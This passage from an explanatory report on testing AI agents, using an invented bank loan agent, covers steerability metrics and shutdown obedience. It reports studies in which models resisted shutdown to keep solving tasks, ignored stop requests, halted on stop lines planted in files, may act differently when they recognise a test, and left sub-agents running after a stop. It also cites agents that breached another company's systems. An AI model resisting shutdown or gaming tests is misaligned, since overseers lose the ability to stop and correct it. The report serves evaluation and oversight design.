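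Feedback helped less than one would expect. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96.31% formality, and its first attempt scored 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. The next two attempts changed only the last words, and the fifth was identical to the second. The error was within the experiment's tolerance of 0.1, but four rounds of correction hardly reduced it.

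Coverage is the share of desired values that lie in the estimated controllable set. Steering calibration is how closely the output matches the request. Either measure was sometimes high when the other was low.

| Task | Model | Coverage | Match between request and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a text, with examples | Qwen3-4B | Full | Median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Odd or even number, with examples | SmolLM3-3B | Incomplete | Nearly perfect on average |
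| Colour saturation of an image | FLUX-s and SDXL | Full | Correlation below 0.1 |

SmolLM3-3B could be right nearly every time and still fail on coverage, because a few bad starting points are enough to shrink the controllable set. The image models covered every level of saturation, but the level they produced barely depended on the prompt.

Larger models did better. Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality scale rose with size. But the 14-billion-parameter model, working without examples, still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, so the model was only modestly better than a random number generator. (The paper gives the length of these dialogues as one turn in one place and five in another.)

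A random number generator would get full coverage, because it eventually produces every value from every starting point, even though its output does not depend on the request. So coverage cannot establish control without calibration. Coverage is still worth measuring, because poor calibration is sometimes easy to correct. If a model reliably returns 0.5 when asked for 0.3, the user can ask for 0.3 whenever they want 0.5. This correction is impossible if the output is unrelated to the request, or if the model never returns 0.5.

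Results also varied a lot by task, so an assessor can't infer from one attribute how well a model will do on another. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, while Qwen3-4B covered only 7% and often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". But Gemma3-4B failed to cover both outcomes when asked for an odd or an even number, a task Qwen3-4B did perfectly. FLUX-s, the best image model at counting, was off by an average of 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects.

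The percentages come from small models and simple attributes, so they are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The guarantees also hold only for the chosen inputs, readout and starting points. An output is "unreachable" if inputs drawn in the chosen way rarely produce it, but someone who knows an unusual prompt might produce it every time. This limitation is acceptable for a bank that wants to show its agent can apply a 35% limit, but not for a developer who wants to show that a model will never give bomb-making instructions.

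### When a person does the steering

A manager doesn't send requests at random. They look at the result and try again, and how far they get depends on their skill and on the interface as well as on the model. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured this by separating two reasons for disappointment. If *r* is the value a user places on an output, then

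best possible *r* − *r* achieved = (best possible *r* − best *r* the model can produce) + (best *r* the model can produce − *r* achieved)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate steerability, Vafa and colleagues had a model generate an image, then showed it to a person and asked them to reproduce it with the same model. The model had already produced the image, so any failure had to come from the steering.

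The study tested ten image models with 277 participants, who had five attempts to produce each goal image. Other people rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A language model that rewrote each participant's first prompt, without seeing the goal image or the generated one, achieved 52% of the improvement that participants made between their first and best attempts. About half of the participants' apparent learning may therefore have come from having more tries.

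In a smaller study, people tried to make five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reproduce a rewritten headline without using its words. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. Laboratories have since replaced these models, so the numbers are dated, but the procedure works on any model.

Vafa and colleagues more than doubled the average improvement by letting people choose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting a prompt, and by training the system to make useful suggestions through this interface. They also note that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable. Similarly, the bank could make its agent look very steerable by offering the manager just two debt limits, so an assessor should check that the manager would actually want those limits.

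### Changes nobody asked for

A test that measures only one attribute cannot detect changes in others. If the manager tightens the debt rule and the agent also becomes harsher on people who have recently changed jobs, the agent will still pass a test of the debt rule alone.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat each text as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Let *z*₀ be the original, *z*\* the requested result and *ẑ* the actual one. The steering error is the distance between *z*\* and *ẑ*. They split it into the part that lies along the requested direction and the part at right angles to it:

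miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ length of the requested change

orthogonality = error at right angles to it ÷ length of the actual change

Suppose the manager wants refusals for excessive debt to rise by six percentage points and refusals for employment history to stay the same, but debt refusals rise by four points and employment refusals by three. The agent fell two points short of the requested six, so miscalibration is 2/6, or 0.33. The actual change has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, and its component at right angles to the request is 3, so orthogonality is 3/5, or 0.6.

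The experiment used 2,048 requests to rewrite news articles, social media posts, fiction and plot summaries. Each request specified changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 to 0.455 between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly decreased. Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, equivalent to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

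When a request covers three attributes, getting the balance between them wrong also counts as error at right angles, so part of that number is not a side effect in the ordinary sense. But Chang and colleagues found clear side effects when they looked at attributes in pairs. Llama-3.3-70B tended to make a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. It also had more trouble making a text harder to read and less formal (steering error 0.535) than changing both in the same direction (0.404).

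Telling the model to leave everything else alone helped little. Generating many versions and keeping the best worked better but took a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the steering error itself, using two attributes. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The low starting value was partly misleading, because the untrained model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. When they rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, these nearly vanished, but its miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than before training. An assessor should therefore never report side effects without also reporting how much of the requested change the model made.

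### Which control point to use

Prompting and activation steering are two ways to steer a model. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. On current evidence, it usually works less well than prompting, although it looks more like a control dial because a single setting adjusts its strength.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with activation methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They set targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express enthusiasm, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to include the word "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level. The best activation method fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the narrowest, and the other two activation methods fell almost to zero.

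Agents add a further difficulty because they can make a correct first decision and still fail at the steps that follow. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering helped an agent decide when to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With one activation method, Qwen3-8B made slightly more correct decisions than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but succeeded less often in the steps that followed (16.25% against 24.5%). The loan agent might ask for a missing payslip, as instructed, and then ignore it when it arrives, so a test should follow the agent through to its final recommendation.

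Activation steering has side effects too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse worsened its social behaviour, including by making it flatter the user more. Across the interventions it tested, unintended changes in social behaviour and moral judgement exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, while changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. A test can also miss a side effect if it gives the behaviour no chance to appear. To address this, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) runs every intervention on six sets of prompts at five strengths and fits a line to measure how fast each behaviour changes. The bank could use the same design for ordinary instructions by testing several debt limits on several kinds of applicant.

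### What "stricter" does

The bank rents its model, so the manager has to steer it with words or numbers. Words such as "strict" push models in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that classify content as safe or unsafe, first with strict instructions and then with lenient ones. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of those changes went in the intended direction. So if the bank's supplier replaced the model, the same sentence could make the agent twice as strict.

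Exam marking is a closer parallel to judging loan files, and it has been tested with larger models. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tried "strict" and "lenient" instructions on two computer science exams. "Strict" raised GPT-5.5's marking error from 2.43 to 4.43 on one exam but only from 3.54 to 3.70 on the other. On the first exam, "lenient" cut GPT-5.4's error from 4.69 to 2.69, but only because the model had been marking too low. Similarly, if the bank's agent is too generous, the instruction "be stricter" will seem well calibrated until someone corrects that bias.

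Another problem with finer gradations is that people may not agree on what they mean. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how Claude Haiku converts ten intensity words into numbers, but it has no human answers to compare them with yet. Without those answers, if a manager asks for "slightly stricter" and gets a five-point change, nobody can tell whether the agent is badly calibrated or the manager uses "slightly" in an unusual way.

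*FlexGuard* (2026), a content filter, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and a cut-off sets how strict the filter is, for instance 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. The strict setting therefore blocks every text that the loose one blocks, which a change of wording can't guarantee.

### Testing the loan agent

The bank needs a readout for strictness, such as the highest ratio of debt payments to income at which the agent still recommends approval. This effective limit is a better choice than the share of refusals, which depends on who happens to apply. To find the limit, the tester copies an application several times, changes only the debt payments, and notes where approval turns into refusal.

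Except for the sample sizes, the figures in this example are invented. The permitted inputs are instructions that name a debt limit between 25% and 50%. The tester divides that range into ten bins of 2.5 points and draws the starting points from last year's applications. The formulas again require 194 runs for each of 73 applications. If the agent has a single cut-off, four copies are enough to find the right bin, so the test takes 56,648 recommendations and costs about £1,130 at 2p each.

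The payslip fault would show up immediately. It makes every weekly-paid applicant's debt ratio about 4.3 times too high, so a 35% limit set by the manager is effectively about 8% for these applicants, and even a 50% limit is effectively only 11.5%. As a result, no permitted instruction reaches any of the ten bins. If one applicant in eight is paid weekly, the chance that 73 random applications include none of them is below one in 10,000, so the estimated controllable set will almost certainly be empty. But if the tester had used only monthly-paid applicants, the same test could have reported full coverage at the same 95% confidence.

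Once the bank has fixed the fault, the tester plots the effective limit against the one the manager named. This is more useful than calculating an average error because it distinguishes an agent that is always two points too strict, which the manager can allow for, from one that is erratic.

To check for side effects, the tester can have the agent list its reasons for each refusal. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models as mortgage underwriters, has the model choose from nine standard codes, including debt-to-income ratio, credit history and employment history. If the manager lowers the debt limit, refusals for debt should rise and the other codes should appear as often as before. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, though, so the tester should also use paired files, as in the test for tracking. The audit's pairs differ only in the income level and minority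 share of the applicant's neighbourhood. The bank should run such pairs before and after it tightens the rule, since the agent might treat the two files in a pair differently under the stricter rule even if it did not before.

The result is a control claim about steering. It might state that when the manager names a limit between 25% and 50%, the effective limit lies within one point of it for at least 95 of every 100 applications from the next working day, and that refusals for other reasons change by no more than one point. (A stop command is an input with a target too, but it needs tests of its own.)

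The bank could also have ordinary software apply the limit instead of the agent. The agent would read the documents and report income and debts, and the software would divide debts by income and compare the result with the manager's number. The limit itself would then be calibrated exactly. This would not help the weekly-paid applicants, because the software would still use the income that the agent had misread.

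## Testing whether an AI system stops when told to

The loan agent halted in all 40 of the engineer's tests, but those tests cover only part of what the bank needs. Someone also has to give the order at the right time, and the bank has to be able to cope once the agent has stopped. Researchers have worked out exactly how these requirements are related.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the shutdown problem with a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing can affect the next:

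*D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*

*D*₁ is what the agent does before anyone tries to stop it, such as writing the summary on the manager's screen. *H* is the human's instruction, with *H* = 0 meaning "shut down". *D*₂ is the agent's response, and *S* = 0 means that the agent and any sub-agents have shut down. *U* is the value of the outcome to the human, with zero as neutral. The diagram separates *D*₂ from *S* because an agent may agree to stop after handing its work to other programs that continue it. It also allows for a button that shuts the agent down without its agreement.

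The account then defines three conditions.

- **Obedience:** *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The system shuts down whenever someone tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** if *E*[*U* | *pa*] < *E*[*U*ₛ₌₀ | *pa*], then *H* = 0. Here *pa* is everything the human can see when deciding, and *U*ₛ₌₀ is the value of the outcome if the system shuts down. The human orders a shutdown whenever carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping.
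- **Caution:** *E*[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0. On average, a shutdown does not leave the human below the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system is beneficial, meaning that *E*[*U*] ≥ 0, if all three conditions hold. The proof has four steps.

1. Divide the situations the human might face into those in which carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping, and all the others.
2. Where carrying on is worse, a vigilant human orders a shutdown and an obedient system shuts down. The expected value is therefore exactly that of stopping.
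3. In all other situations, carrying on is at least as good as stopping, because that is how step 1 divided them.
4. So the average over all situations is at least *E*[*U*ₛ₌₀], which caution guarantees is not negative.

Suppose the loan agent works well in nine weeks out of ten and is then worth £10,000 a week to the bank, compared with having no agent. In the tenth week a fault costs £200,000 unless the manager stops the agent at once. A stopped week is worth nothing either way, because staff decide by hand as they did before. (All these figures are invented.)

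| Situation at the bank | Average value of a week, in thousands of pounds |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Obedience fails: the agent ignores half of all stop orders | 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (−200) = −1 |
| Vigilance fails: nobody gives the order | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11 |
| Caution fails: the bank has dismissed the staff who decided by hand, and a stopped week costs 150 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−150) = −6 |

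When caution fails, the manager still stops the faulty agent, because stopping it loses £150,000 and leaving it running loses £200,000. If a week's stoppage cost £250,000, even a vigilant manager would leave the faulty agent running. An agent can therefore become too expensive to stop even if it obeys every order.

Vigilance also depends on what the manager can see. If the screen looked the same in good weeks and bad ones, letting the agent run would lose the bank an average of £11,000 a week, so a vigilant manager would have to stop it every week. The bank would then lose no money, but it would miss out on the £9,000 a week it could have earned with a better screen.

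An assessor has to know what the bank values to judge vigilance and caution, but needs only a definition of shutdown to judge obedience, so obedience is the natural starting point for testing the machine. Finding out whether and how fast the manager notices a fault requires tests on people.

### Why the tester has to give the order

The "do" in the formula for obedience means that someone sets *H* to 0 from outside, whatever the circumstances. Past use offers evidence only of a weaker property, which Carey and Everitt call obedience "on distribution". A system has this property if, in the situations that normally arise, it never keeps running after an order to stop. A system that nobody has ever tried to stop meets this condition automatically.

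Suppose the bank's log shows 25 stops last year, all successful. If staff made all of them on Sunday evenings for maintenance, the log doesn't show whether the agent would stop on a busy Tuesday with 30 files half read. The reason for stopping also determined the conditions in which the agent had to stop. A tester can break this link by stopping the agent at random times, including times when nobody at the bank would want it to stop.

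Testing orders that nobody currently wants to give is useful because people change their minds. A system could also work out for itself when it ought to stop, a property that Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. A cautious system with this property is beneficial on average too, but it may carry on after an order that it treats as mistaken. If a new head of lending decided on principle to end AI recommendations, an obedient agent would stop, but an agent that went by the bank's earlier wishes might not. The second agent's log would show no earlier failures to stop, because every previous order had come when it would have stopped anyway.

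### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires an agent to do more than obey. The agent must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it and any new agents it creates.

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that earns one score for its task and another for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the task is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If a shutdown is worth 15, the agent gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found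 no design that met all their requirements. Carey and Everitt later proposed an algorithm that enforces obedience, vigilance and caution directly, but it requires a specification of what people value, and a designer who could provide one would have much less need for a stop button.

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives an AI agent a reason to defer to people. The agent shares the human's interests but is unsure what they are, and it can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human will allow the action only if it is good. The reason to wait weakens as the human makes more mistakes, and if the human chooses wrongly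 more than 40% of the time, waiting is worth less than acting at once.

### What shutdown experiments have found

These arguments concern agents with known goals, but nobody can work out a trained model's goals from its design. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also questions how general the incentive to avoid shutdown is. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have several goals, and one of them might be to respect what people want. So people have to run experiments to find out how a given model behaves.

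In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

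Clearer instructions greatly reduced the models' resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models, either by explaining how to comply or by giving a reason for the shutdown.

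Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that these rates are weak evidence of whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. The models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think a shutdown was more important. The task could not cause serious harm, and the evidence came from one study of one task. Once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

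This is a good reason not to predict a catastrophe from a test that uses maths problems, but it should not reassure the bank. A manager in a hurry may send a short order with no explanation. If a change of wording can reduce a model's resistance from about 90% to 2%, the bank has to test the exact words that its stop button sends.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, covers more tasks and newer models. It inserts a stop request into a recording of an agent at work and records how a model responds. The study tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Six wordings of the request and ten positions per task gave 3,000 planned trials per model for each collection. The models could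 check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

| Model | Did not comply, SWE-bench | Did not comply, Terminal-Bench | Did not comply, SWE-chat | Agreed to stop, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% |
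| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% |

The two Terminal-Bench columns do not add up to 100%, because some responses, such as empty ones, neither agreed to stop nor counted as non-compliance. Fable 5 has a non-compliance rate of zero on Terminal-Bench, but 6.1% of its responses were in neither category. Biyani and colleagues also excluded some badly formatted Terminal-Bench responses, which removed 7.9% of Kimi K3's planned trials. The bank should be stricter and count every attempt that does not end in a confirmed halt as a failure.

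The safety researcher's doubt about stopping an agent near the end of a task has some support. On SWE-bench, non-compliance across all models rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and some responses gave nearly finished work as the reason for continuing. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Since there is no general pattern, the bank has to test every stage of an application.

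The wording of the request also affected compliance in this experiment. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, but with only 1% of requests that gave the task's cancellation as the reason. Being able to check the signature reduced non-compliance in most cases but did not eliminate it. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

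In separate Terminal-Bench runs without any means of checking, Qwen failed to comply 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 23%. Biyani and colleagues also placed unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such cases, and Qwen in none. A bank should therefore measure false stops as well as disobedience, because otherwise it might choose an agent that any applicant could halt with a line of text in a payslip.

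Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and recorded only their replies, so they measured whether a model agreed to stop, not whether a running process ended. The engineer at the bank tested the process but not necessarily the model's agreement. Rates like those in the table matter a great deal if the stop button sends the agent a message, but much less if it cuts off the agent's access to the files and the queue. The assessor should find out which kind of button the bank has before designing the test.

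### What a run without failures proves

If a system fails to stop with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at that level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a bound of 1%, the formula gives about 300 failure-free trials, which is the number the manager's control claim requires. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

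One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the bank would then need 473 trials in total, with no other failure, to support a bound of 1%. The bank must set the number of trials in advance and report all of them. If it fixed the agent after a failure, it would have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The formula also assumes that each trial provides fresh information. On SWE-bench, Grok 4.6 had no failures in 3,000 trials, which seems to give a bound of 0.1%. But those trials used only 50 tasks, with 60 trials on each, and a model that stops once during a task will probably stop again during the same task. If ρ is the correlation between results on the same task, the effective number of trials is roughly

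3,000 / (1 + 59ρ)

If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 435 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.7%. If every trial on a task had the same result, they would provide only as much evidence as 50, and the bound would be 5.8%. Biyani and colleagues warn that seeing no failures does not prove the risk is zero. At the bank, 300 stops on 300 different applications are much better evidence than 300 stops on the same one.

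### When the agent recognises the test

A bound from testing applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Suppose an agent always stops when it recognises a test, but sometimes fails to stop otherwise. Only the trials it didn't recognise are then evidence about real use. If it recognised 270 of 300 trials, only the other 30 count, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. If it recognised all of them, the test sets no bound at all. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the agent would recognise those too.

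The tester usually doesn't know how many trials the agent recognised as tests. Biyani and colleagues approached this indirectly by asking two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the judges could hardly tell the SWE-chat tests from ordinary work. However, the scores reflect only the judges' impressions of the transcripts, and the models under test might have picked up on other clues.

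The models did not consistently disobey more often in tests that were harder to recognise as tests. Qwen and Kimi K3 complied less often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, while DeepSeek complied more often. The two collections also differ in their tasks, interfaces and scoring, so these results cannot show whether any model behaved better because it recognised a test.

The bank can make its own tests hard to recognise by using the live system, ordinary applications and the real button, and by giving the order partway through the work. In SWE-chat, the judges thought requests that came late in a recording looked less like tests than early ones did, perhaps because more of the agent's ordinary work came before them. Live tests delay real applicants, so the bank would have to keep the tests short and have staff ready to finish processing the applications.

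### What to record at each stop

A perfect record of obedience shows only that the system stopped, but how it stopped can matter just as much. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older systems that people have to be able to stop. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, but stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. Stopping one train affects others on the network. Stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

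In an invented trial, a tester at the bank presses the button at 14:00. The agent issues its last recommendation two seconds later, but three refusal letters leave the queue at 14:01, and a sub-agent keeps requesting credit records from an outside agency until 14:07. Twelve applications are left half read.

**Time to halt** is the time between the order to stop and the last action by any part of the system. In this trial it is seven minutes, although the engineer's test would have recorded two seconds. The tester should report the slowest halts as well as the average. If 299 halts took two seconds each and one took ten minutes, the average would be only four seconds.

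**Work left half done** is the number of unfinished tasks, together with what staff need to know to complete them. The most dangerous files are those that look finished. If the agent has recorded an applicant's income but not yet their debts, an officer might read the blank as zero debt and approve the loan.

**Copies and sub-agents still running** can be counted only if the bank keeps a list of everything the agent has started. The tester should check that list right after the halt and again an hour later, in case a scheduled job has restarted something. Tracing agents afterwards can take days. According to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

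**Reversibility** measures what share of the agent's recent actions staff can undo, and how much effort or money that takes. The bank can withdraw a recommendation that is still on the officer's screen, but not a refusal letter that has reached the applicant. The tester should also restart the agent and check that it doesn't repeat work or lose files.

Recording half-finished work and irreversible actions also gives the bank evidence about caution, because both are drawbacks of a stop. In this trial, the halt missed its target because of the three letters, even though the agent obeyed within two seconds. Like the chemical plant, the bank could shut down in a fixed order, first holding the letters, then stopping the sub-agents, and then the agent. This new stop procedure would need its own 300 trials.

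## Measuring how much the human influences the outcome

The bank's loan officer signs every decision but might not change any of them. The simplest way to check is to count the files in which the officer departs from the agent's recommendation, but such counts are hard to compare between banks. Five reversals in 100 files matter more at a bank whose agent refuses almost nobody than at one whose agent refuses half of all applicants. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, provides a measure that accounts for this difference in refusal rates.

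### Entropy and causal responsibility

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a result before anyone knows it. If a result *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. If a bank refuses 20% of applications, each decision has an entropy of 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. This is less than for a fair coin because the decisions are easier to predict: someone who always guesses "approved" will be right four times out of five.

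The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. The mutual information between *X* and *Y*, *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), is how much knowing one reduces the average uncertainty about the other.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used these quantities to define a person's causal responsibility, which is the share of an outcome's variation that comes from the human and not from the machine's advice. If *Y* is the advice and *X* is the human's choice, then

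Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The score is 0 if the advice always predicts the choice, and 1 if the advice is no help in predicting it. To calculate it, the bank only has to sort its files into four groups. Suppose the agent recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the officer reverses 50 recommendations, half of them in each direction. (All the bank's figures are again invented.)

| | Officer refuses | Officer approves |
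|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends refusal | 175 | 25 |
| Agent recommends approval | 25 | 775 |

We can calculate the score using the identity *H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*). The entropy of the four groups together, *H*(*X*,*Y*), is 0.991 bits, and the entropy of the agent's recommendations, *H*(*Y*), is 0.722 bits, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is 0.269 bits. The officer also refuses 200 applicants in total, so *H*(*X*) is 0.722 bits as well, and the score is 0.269/0.722, or 0.37. At 60 files a day, this officer makes three reversals a day. An officer who reversed only 10 files in 1,000, or three a week at the same workload, would score 0.11.

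The score is 0.37 even though the officer changed 5% of the decisions, because reversals are rare and not knowing where they will fall adds a lot of uncertainty. The score is therefore not the share of decisions the officer made. It also depends on the agent's refusal rate. If the officer departs from 5% of each kind of recommendation, the score is 0.29 when the agent refuses half of all applicants and 0.80 when it refuses 2%.

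When the human's choice is not final, as in a car that can override its driver, the definition uses the final action instead. Douer and Meyer also point out that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same score, because they receive the same information and can produce the same outcomes. If the bank sent out refusals unless the officer blocked them, the score would change only if the officer's decisions changed.

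### Influence and good judgement

The main objection to this measure follows from its definition, which scores officers by how poorly the agent's recommendations predict their decisions. An officer who ignores the agent and flips a coin for every file scores 1, the highest possible score, despite getting about half the decisions wrong. An officer who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome but scores 0, because the recommendations predict the decisions perfectly.

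The score depends little on the officer's judgement, as the payslip fault shows. Suppose 125 of 1,000 applicants are paid weekly and the agent recommends refusing all of them, although 100 deserve a loan. It also correctly recommends refusing 175 others, for a total of 300 refusals. An officer who finds and reverses the 100 mistakes scores 0.38, the same as one who reverses 100 of the refusals at random and gets only about 33 of them right.

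Along with the score, the bank should therefore report what share of the officer's reversals were right and what share of the agent's mistakes the officer reversed. The careful officer has 100% on both and the random one about 33%. To find out which reversals were right, the bank can eventually check whether approved applicants repaid their loans. It can never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so experienced colleagues would have to judge a sample of those applications again without seeing what the agent or the officer decided.

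A low score is also ambiguous. An officer who reads every document and independently reaches the agent's conclusion gets the same score as one who signs without reading. Even an officer who never saw the recommendations would score low if the officer and the agent drew the same conclusions from the same payslips. The formula measures the human's unique contribution, so a decision the machine would have made anyway does not raise the score. That is reasonable for measuring influence but would be unfair for measuring effort.

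Douer and Meyer assume that the system is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time and can be estimated from a long enough record. Learning and fatigue break this assumption, and the model also does not account for the time a decision takes. If the officer reverses 5% of recommendations for six months and none for the next six, the score for the whole year is 0.22, although the officer now has no influence. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to check whether the score stabilizes. The bank could do this monthly, though a month with a dozen reversals gives only a rough figure.

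The score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular refusal. It also does not determine legal responsibility, which depends on people's duties and authority. But it can show that a bank is blaming an officer for outcomes the officer hardly affected.

### What happened in the laboratory

The model predicts that a person's share will shrink as the machine gets better at the task. Douer and Meyer worked through an example about weapons, assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. The operator's score falls below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 when the machine is three times as good. These scores quantify the difficulty Bainbridge described for people who have to check a computer. The operator keeps a substantial share only by adding something the machine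 lacks, such as information from a separate source. For example, a loan officer could phone the applicant's employer.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. (The paper misprints the identity used above, subtracting *H*(*X*) instead of *H*(*Y*).) In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. They saw a series of rectangles and judged from the height of each whether it represented an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be taller. A red or green signal showed a machine's classification of the item. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

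The experimenters set the difficulty by changing how much the two kinds of rectangle overlapped. On their own, half the students could be right only about 69% of the time, and the other half about 87%. Each student judged 100 items with an aid that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time.

In the second experiment, all 30 students worked with the harder rectangles. The two aids were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so heavily towards catching defects that it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones.

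| Experiment | Person's accuracy alone | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% accurate | 0.69 | 0.77 |
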